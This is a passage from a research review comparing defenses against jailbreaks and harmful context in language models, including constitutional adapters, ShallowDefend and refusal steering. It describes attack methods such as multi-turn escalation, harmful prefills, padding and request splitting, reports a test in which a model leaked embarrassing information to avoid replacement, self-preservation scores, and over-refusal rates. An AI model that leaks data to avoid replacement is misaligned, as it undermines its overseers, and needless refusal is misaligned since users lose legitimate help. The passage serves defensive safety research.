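The trained Qwen refused about 193 of the 340 harmless XSB requests, up from about 53 before training. Other defenses trained on the same data also refused more, so the problem is not unique to this method. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which fits the conversation scores, which fell slightly for Llama and rose for Qwen, but not the increase in refusals.

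The average score on six general tests changed by less than a point, so training did little damage to the model's knowledge. The tests used plain text without the chat format, so the model did not write an assessment or decision. They therefore did not measure whether it can still use a conversation well when the defense is active.

The training data may explain many of the refusals. Every conversation was either an attack or an ordinary dialogue, so the model had little chance to learn that a sensitive subject can be harmless. The method that trains models to recover from flawed reasoning included harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and it did not increase over-refusal. Including more ordinary dialogues in the mixture helped ShallowDefend only slightly, perhaps because the model needs harmless examples that involve sensitive subjects, such as the moderator's request to sort harmful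 answers.

In a second version, an outside classifier judged the reply, and the model could also redirect the user to something safe. This version averaged 92.9% safe replies on Llama and 87.6% on Qwen. Each version was safer than the other on one of the two models, and the researchers could not determine why.

When the researchers removed the decision line from this second version but kept the assessment, safety fell so far that Llama did worse against human attackers than with no defense. Removing the assessment but keeping the decision lowered safety much less. Apparently, a model can describe a user's intent and then ignore that description when it responds, unless it also has to state a decision.

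### Judgment computed from the same context

All of these methods face the same objection. No separate part of the model reads only trustworthy text, so the model's judgment about its context is computed from that same context, and whatever misleads the model can also mislead its judgment. A clever argument may make a harmful request seem justified, and a long history may make it seem normal.

Explaining the reasons for a rule could make this worse. The ITPro opinion article *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* argues that asking Claude to understand and ideally agree with its limits seems to invite debate about them. A model that holds a limit for a reason might give it up when someone appears to refute that reason, a risk it would avoid by holding the limit without one.

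The natural reply is that training fixes a model's values before any context arrives, and no argument in the context changes the weights. A person with settled values can hear a good case for betraying a friend, fail to find the flaw in it, and still refuse. Anthropic likewise tells Claude to keep to its hard constraints even when it cannot answer an argument against them.

However, a model with fixed weights can still behave differently in different contexts, because the weights determine how it responds to each one, including misleading ones. In the Bayesian account, training might only lower the prior odds of harmful conduct, or it might reduce the weight of certain kinds of evidence, so that a history of bad conduct or a plea for an exception has little effect however long it is. Training would fully answer the objection only if it reduced the weight of such evidence.

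The experiments on Claude do not show which of these happened. Kutasov and colleagues describe their documents and stories as changing the model's prior expectations about how AIs behave, which suggests the first. But they did not vary the length of the context or have anyone argue with the model over many turns, so they measured low rates of misconduct only for a model facing a temptation, not a persistent opponent. Their results do partly count against the worry about explanations, because replies that gave reasons produced better conduct than replies that showed only the right action, at least when nobody was attacking the reasons.

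Ma and colleagues tested this more directly. They replaced the model's assessment and decision with text that ended in COMPLY, so that its own output contained the wrong judgment, and let it write the reply. The untrained models mostly followed that judgment. The trained ones remained far safer, and the trained Llama was almost as safe as when it made its own decision. So training had affected more than the choice of label. It had also made the models less likely to follow a bad judgment in their context.

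In the reverse test, they supplied the decision REFUSE, followed it with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a handful of tokens. The trained Llama stayed safe for longer, but its protection faded as the harmful text grew, and the trained Qwen was only slightly better than the untrained one. As the objection predicts, training delayed the point at which the context took over but did not remove it.

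Neither test involved a real argument. The attacks on ShallowDefend were fixed scripts, so the attacker could not read the model's assessment and respond to it. Ma and colleagues leave attackers who can adapt in this way to future work. A visible assessment might even help those attackers by showing them what the model flags as suspicious.

There is better evidence that argument changes a model's opinions, as it did in Geng and colleagues' debates. But many of those debates were about dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so a changed opinion doesn't necessarily mean the model lost its values. OpenAI's admission that safety training can degrade in long conversations is more worrying, but OpenAI gave no figures.

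The objection also overlooks that context is the model's main source of evidence, not only a source of error. In Zhang and colleagues' work on inserted checks, a probe detected harmful replies more easily as the replies grew longer. Likewise, when an attack is spread over seven turns, the user's purpose is clearer at the seventh turn than at the first. The difficulty is getting the model to evaluate the conversation when the preceding text makes it likely to simply continue. A fresh assistant header prompts this evaluation from outside the model, and the decision line prompts it through a trained habit.

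A model with perfectly stable values could still misjudge context, because judgment also depends on facts that training cannot supply in advance. Suppose someone writes that they work at a poison-control center and asks what dose of a common medicine is dangerous. A caring model should help a nurse and be careful with a person in crisis, but it may have only the user's claim to tell it which one is asking. If the claim is false, the model can do harm even though its values haven't changed.

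Fixed rules protect against some harmful context. A rule against helping with weapons of mass destruction applies whether or not the user is a scientist, so lying about being one doesn't help. But an equally strict rule would be a poor one for questions about the dose of a common medicine, since most people who ask have good reasons. A model also has to recognize that a request falls under a rule, which it can do only by reading the context. Someone can split a forbidden request into several innocent-looking questions to keep the model from recognizing that the rule applies.

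## How do the approaches compare on the same tests?

A developer who wants a model to resist harmful context can write instructions into the system message, steer the model's activations, or train values into its weights. Most studies test only one of these approaches, which makes it hard to choose between them. For example, Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd against Crescendo, an attack that escalates a harmful request over several turns. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) also used Crescendo, but with different models and a different judge, so the two papers' success rates are not comparable. However, *Constitutional Adapters* used the same tests for instructions, steering and training on a constitution, so its results for those three can be compared.

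### Two sets of documents and a subtraction

Lowet and Kurzeja wanted a small add-on that makes a finished model act on a constitution. They first trained add-ons on harmful requests and jailbreaks, but these add-ons generalized poorly to unfamiliar attacks. They then switched to attack-free examples of an AI behaving well, the kind of data used in *Teaching Claude Why*.

To produce the documents, Claude Opus 5 extracted principles from Claude's constitution, invented situations that test each principle, and wrote a document about each situation. Most documents are stories about an AI character, but some are conversations in which a user asks an AI for advice about a dilemma. Claude then scored the documents, and software discarded the weak ones and any that mentioned Claude or Anthropic. About 18,000 documents remained, totaling 45 million tokens.

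The same process produced a control set of about the same size from a handbook on careful work. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the handbook to match the constitution's structure and tone, but the handbook doesn't cover ethics, honesty or oversight. One section is called "Mistakes and spoiled work", and the documents generated from the handbook are about things like gardening and planning a trip.

The researchers trained one add-on on each set, leaving the model's own weights frozen, and subtracted the handbook version from the constitution version. They did this for two types of add-on. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to some of the model's weight matrices, W. With C for the constitution and K for the handbook, the subtraction is:

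W ← W + α · (B_C·A_C − B_K·A_K)

The strength, α, is normally 1. The combined adapter has about one parameter for every 11,000 in the model.

The other type is a steering vector whose size depends on the activations, h, at each token:

f(h) = max(0, w·h + b) · v

h ← h + α · [f_C(h) − f_K(h)]

Here v is the direction of the push, while w and b determine its size. If w·h + b is negative, that vector adds nothing. After the subtraction, Lowet and Kurzeja call both types constitutional adapters.

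The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two sets share. The same model wrote both in the same formats, so training on either one shifts a model away from its original training text and toward the same style. The remainder should mostly be the content of the constitution.

Two results suggest fairly strongly that the handbook add-ons did not simply learn to comply with everything. The add-ons made the model less safe when used alone, so this was a possibility, and it would have meant that subtracting them just added refusals. But when the researchers applied them in reverse, with α set to −1, the model's defenses also weakened, whereas reversing a tendency to comply should have strengthened them. The handbook vectors were also almost perpendicular to the direction associated with refusal. These results do not show exactly what the subtraction removes.

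### Single-turn attacks

The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, a short safety message and a 4,900-word abridgment of the constitution. For refusal steering, they averaged the model's activations separately over harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered, then added 0.3 times the difference between the two averages to its activations at every token.

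The table shows the harmful-compliance rate with no defense and how many percentage points each defense lowered it by. Each figure is an average over the attacks in its column. Figures for the trained add-ons are also averaged over three training runs. "Adaptive single-turn" is PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the replies.

| Defense | Four fixed single-turn attacks | Adaptive single-turn attack | Two multi-turn attacks |
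|---|---|---|---|
| None (harmful-compliance rate) | 35% | 44% | 97% |
| Safety instruction | 22 points lower | 18 | 4 |
| Constitution as an instruction | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| Refusal steering | 24 | 41 | 8 |
| Constitution only, LoRA | 32 | 25 | 14 |
| Constitution only, steering vector | 26 | 10 | 16 |
| Handbook subtracted, LoRA | 31 | 41 | 30 |
| Handbook subtracted, steering vector | 23 | 31 | 30 |

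An instruction did about as well as refusal steering or a trained steering vector against the fixed attacks, which disguise a request, for example by embedding it in code. The LoRAs did somewhat better. An instruction takes almost no effort to write, so a developer worried only about attacks like these would have little reason to train anything.

Refusal steering may be less dependable than this table suggests. *FineSteer* (2026) reports that fixed refusal vectors worked poorly against ReNeLLM, an attack that hides a request inside a harmless-looking task, because the vectors came from plainer attacks. Lowet and Kurzeja's vector, however, cut that attack's success rate from about 24% to 4%. The two studies used different models and vectors, so a good result for one refusal vector may not apply to another.

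### Instructions after a long text

An instruction might work well in short tests only because it is close to the harmful request. To test this, Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book on the history of horses between the two. As the gap grew, the instructions became less effective, and eventually the model was less safe than with the same padding and no instruction. Refusal steering and the constitution-trained add-ons, which act at every token, remained effective.

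Models also follow instructions less closely as an ordinary conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two chatbots talk to each other under different system prompts. For example, one might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. A Llama 2 model drifted from its own instruction and began to adopt its partner's.

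One explanation is that the instruction's share of the model's attention shrinks. If attention were spread evenly, an instruction of P tokens followed by t other tokens would receive a share of P/(P + t). For a 500-token instruction, this is half after another 500 tokens and less than 1% after 65,536. In the chatbot experiment, however, the share stayed almost constant within each turn and dropped between turns.

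Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the effect on activations by placing the same text after two different prompts. The difference between the resulting activations shrank roughly as:

difference ∝ t^(−α)

Here α is a rate of decay, not the strength of an adapter. It was about 0.55 to 0.7 in the trained models, which were small. At 0.6, making the text sixteen times longer leaves about a fifth of the difference. Increasing the model's attention to the prompt made it follow the instruction better, but also made it echo the instruction in its replies.

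Fading attention probably doesn't fully explain the drift, because it would reduce an instruction's benefit to zero without making the model less safe than before. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) also distinguishes remembering a constraint from applying it, since a model may still be able to recall a rule that it has stopped obeying under social pressure. In the long coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, replacing the history with a summary did not reliably reset the drift.

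*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven models follow a user's instructions over 50 turns, using real requests such as "All responses must be snarky." With one instruction, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three instructions given at the start, it fell by 38%. When the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to its original level, then fell faster than before.

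The padding test may have been a little unfair to prompting, because Lowet and Kurzeja placed their safety instruction only at the start of the context. An application can also repeat the instruction next to the user's latest message, and SafeEnd's refusal worked far better at the end of the context than at the beginning. The test therefore left out the version of prompting most likely to keep working in a long context.

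Their conclusion that moving a defense out of the context "sidesteps long-context decay entirely" is too strong. The padding test used only one of their four fixed attacks, because padding greatly changed the success of the others even without a defense. The effect of padding also varies between models. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents and found that 200,000 tokens of padding raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half its starting rate according to the results section. Both models also got much worse at harmless tasks, so some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with safety.

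A steering method can also weaken as a conversation grows. *DIAL* (2026) trained a model to express a chosen concept at an adjustable strength, then tested it over ten turns. The model scored 0.75 at the tenth turn, while a version trained on longer conversations stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. An add-on may therefore need long texts in its training, even if it acts at every token.

### Attacks that adapt over several turns

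In relative terms, the defenses differ most against the multi-turn attacks in the last column of the table. The attacker was another language model that adjusted each message to the replies so far, typically using about 20 messages per harmful goal. Instructions barely lowered the attacks' success rate, while refusal steering lowered it by 8 points. Constitution training lowered it by about 15 points, and subtracting the handbook as well roughly doubled that reduction, to 30 points.

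Even the best add-ons were a weak defense, since attacks still succeeded against them about two-thirds of the time, compared with 97% against the original model. The benefit also varied from 16 to 41 points between training runs that used the same documents and settings.

A user can weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests without a clever strategy. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) gave a simulated user a single harmful goal and had it keep trying. The simulated user ran on the same model as the assistant, so neither side was more capable. Llama Guard 4 labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

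For short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message, which produced 2,048 possible conversations from each starting point. In one set for a Llama model, the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% to roughly 45% by the assistant's sixth reply, the eleventh message after the opening request. For long conversations, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and goal. The table shows the average share of safe replies.

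| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Salmani and Lewis caution that these results do not show that length caused the decline. The number of turns, the user's repeated requests and the model's concessions all increase as a conversation continues. They found that the simulated user's messages tended to look safer over time while the assistant's replies became less safe, so increasingly blatant requests cannot fully explain the decline. But an innocent-looking follow-up question can still serve a harmful goal.

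A tester could separate these causes by keeping the user's messages the same and replacing the assistant's unsafe replies with refusals. If the next reply were safe, the assistant's earlier unsafe replies would be the more likely cause.

The study also covered only two requests, and the medical one is a poor measure of harm. It asked for things like dosages, which the researchers thought a model should normally leave to a professional. Some of the "unsafe" replies might have been useful to the nurse at the poison-control center. The decline on the weapons request was still large and is more worrying.

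### Misconduct without an attacker

Lowet and Kurzeja also tested whether the model would misbehave when no one was trying to jailbreak it. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 5 played users and tools in long scenarios, and Claude Opus 5 rated six problems from 1 to 10, including encouraging a user's delusions and evading instructions. The original model averaged about 6.3. Steering vectors with the handbook subtracted improved that score by 3.5 points on average, while the corresponding LoRAs and refusal steering each improved it by about 2.4. Neither instruction improved it by a full point.

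Training on the constitution alone made the model worse on self-preservation, by 1.1 to 2.1 points from a starting score of 2.0. Subtracting the handbook version removed most of this harm. The reason is unclear, since the handbook add-ons had little consistent effect on self-preservation by themselves.

In another test, the model worked as an email agent at a fictional company and could leak embarrassing information to serve its goal or avoid being replaced. It did so 39% of the time with no defense, 21% with the constitution as an instruction, 8% with refusal steering, and less than 3% on average with each type of constitution-trained add-on.

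Part of this improvement may come from a loss of ability. Steering vectors trained on the handbook also reduced leaks, by 24 points, though they contained nothing about values. The same vectors lowered accuracy on a tool-use test by 33 points. A leak counted only if the model used a tool to carry it out, so a model that is worse at sending email will leak less. But lost ability can't explain the whole improvement, because one of the subtracted steering vectors lowered tool-use accuracy by only 7 points and still eliminated nearly all the leaks.

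### What constitutional adapters cost

Refusal steering and the two types of constitutional adapter each increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, averaged over two test sets. Results varied widely between training runs. On XSTest, where the original model refused 5% of requests, the LoRAs added between 7 and 35 points. The runs that resisted multi-turn attacks best also refused the most harmless requests, so some of their extra protection probably came from general caution. The run with the best tradeoff was a LoRA that lowered multi-turn attack success by 25 points and raised XSTest refusals by only 7.

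The defenses all lowered general knowledge and grade-school math scores by only a few points, but the LoRAs and steering vectors caused larger losses in coding and tool use. The LoRAs cut the share of coding tasks the model solved from 46% to about 25%, and the steering vectors cut it to about 38%. Both lowered tool-use accuracy from 78% to about 65%. Refusal steering and the safety instruction lowered the coding and tool-use scores by less than two points each.

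A company running a coding assistant could hardly accept the assistant losing almost half of its solved tasks for every user. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest changing the strength, α, while the model runs. A monitor could raise it when someone repeatedly attempts a jailbreak and leave it low for everyone else, without ending the conversation or retraining the model.

Protection and refusals both changed fairly smoothly across strengths from 0.5 to 1.25. Against multi-turn attacks, the LoRAs offered a better tradeoff than refusal steering at every strength tested. The steering vectors gave better protection only at full strength or above, where they also caused more refusals.

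Such a system would depend on the accuracy of its monitor. The monitor might classify the moderator who pastes in twenty harmful answers as a persistent attacker, and the moderator would then get a model that refuses more and writes worse code. The paper proposes the monitor but does not test one.

### Between a mechanism and judgment

Constitutional adapters combine the two kinds of remedy. They are trained on values, as judgment-based character is, but they are applied mechanically. The adapter acts at every token, at a strength the operator sets, and nothing in the conversation can remove it. This helps when the system message itself is harmful, as in Grok's case, because the operator's instructions cannot then supply the defense. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that steering could largely restore a model's good traits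 under malicious system prompts.

But a permanent push toward good conduct may only lower the model's prior for harmful behavior, as ordinary steering does in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, and a long enough series of harmful demonstrations would then overcome it. A LoRA or a steering vector that responds to activations could also reduce the weight of those demonstrations. Lowet and Kurzeja's results do not show which happens, because none of their attacks consists of a long series of such demonstrations.

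The paper and its appendices include no tests of legitimate personas. The only legitimate demonstrations are the worked examples in the grade-school math test, on which the model scored 96% without a defense. That score is weak evidence of whether a user can still teach the model an unfamiliar format, and it doesn't measure whether the model can play a convincing con man for a novelist.

The main results also come from one model with about 4 billion parameters. Three other models, with up to 8 billion parameters and one training run each, showed similar but generally smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, one type of adapter produced degenerate text in the agent tests. Claude models wrote the training documents and judged most of the safety tests, so they may have favored replies that sounded like their own. The researchers checked some of the harmful-compliance ratings by hand. They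 did not compare the adapters with full training on a constitution, and they suspect adapters would add less to a model that has already had that training.

### Methods, tests and costs

The first four rows of the table below use the same model and tests. The other rows come from separate studies, so their drawbacks show what to look for rather than which method is best. A method can also have drawbacks that its study did not test for. For example, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports that activation-capping thresholds set in English do not transfer to other languages.

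| Method | What researchers tested it on | Measured cost or known drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction (Lowet and Kurzeja) | Single-turn and multi-turn attacks, long padding, misconduct | 5 points more XSTest refusals; worse than no defense after long padding |
| Refusal steering (Lowet and Kurzeja) | The same | 10 points more XSTest refusals |
| Constitutional adapter, LoRA (Lowet and Kurzeja) | The same | 7 to 35 points more XSTest refusals; 21 points lower in coding and 14 in tool use |
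| Constitutional adapter, steering vector (Lowet and Kurzeja) | The same | 11 to 32 points more XSTest refusals; 8 points lower in coding and 13 in tool use |
| SafeEnd (Chen and colleagues) | Harmful demonstrations and multi-turn attacks | 0.2 points more XSTest refusals; 0.3 points lower in math |
| Fresh header with a probe (Zhang and colleagues) | Harmful prefills of up to 2,500 tokens and disguised prompts | Flagged 0.4% of XSTest requests; users may see harmful text before the reply stops |
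| Activation capping (Lu and colleagues) | Harmful personas and a few drifting conversations | No overall loss on four general tests; effect on role-play not measured |
| Retraining to break harmful patterns (Ackerman and Panickssery) | Up to 48 harmful or insulting demonstrations | Judges preferred the original model's replies in ordinary conversations |
| RECAP (Peng and colleagues) | Flawed reasoning and disguised requests | No rise in over-refusal; needs reinforcement learning |
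| ShallowDefend (Ma and colleagues) | Multi-turn attacks | 10 to 19 points more XSTest refusals |
| Training on ethical advice (Kutasov and colleagues) | Three fictional scenarios and a broader audit | 3 million tokens of further training; little effect without a final rewrite against the constitution |
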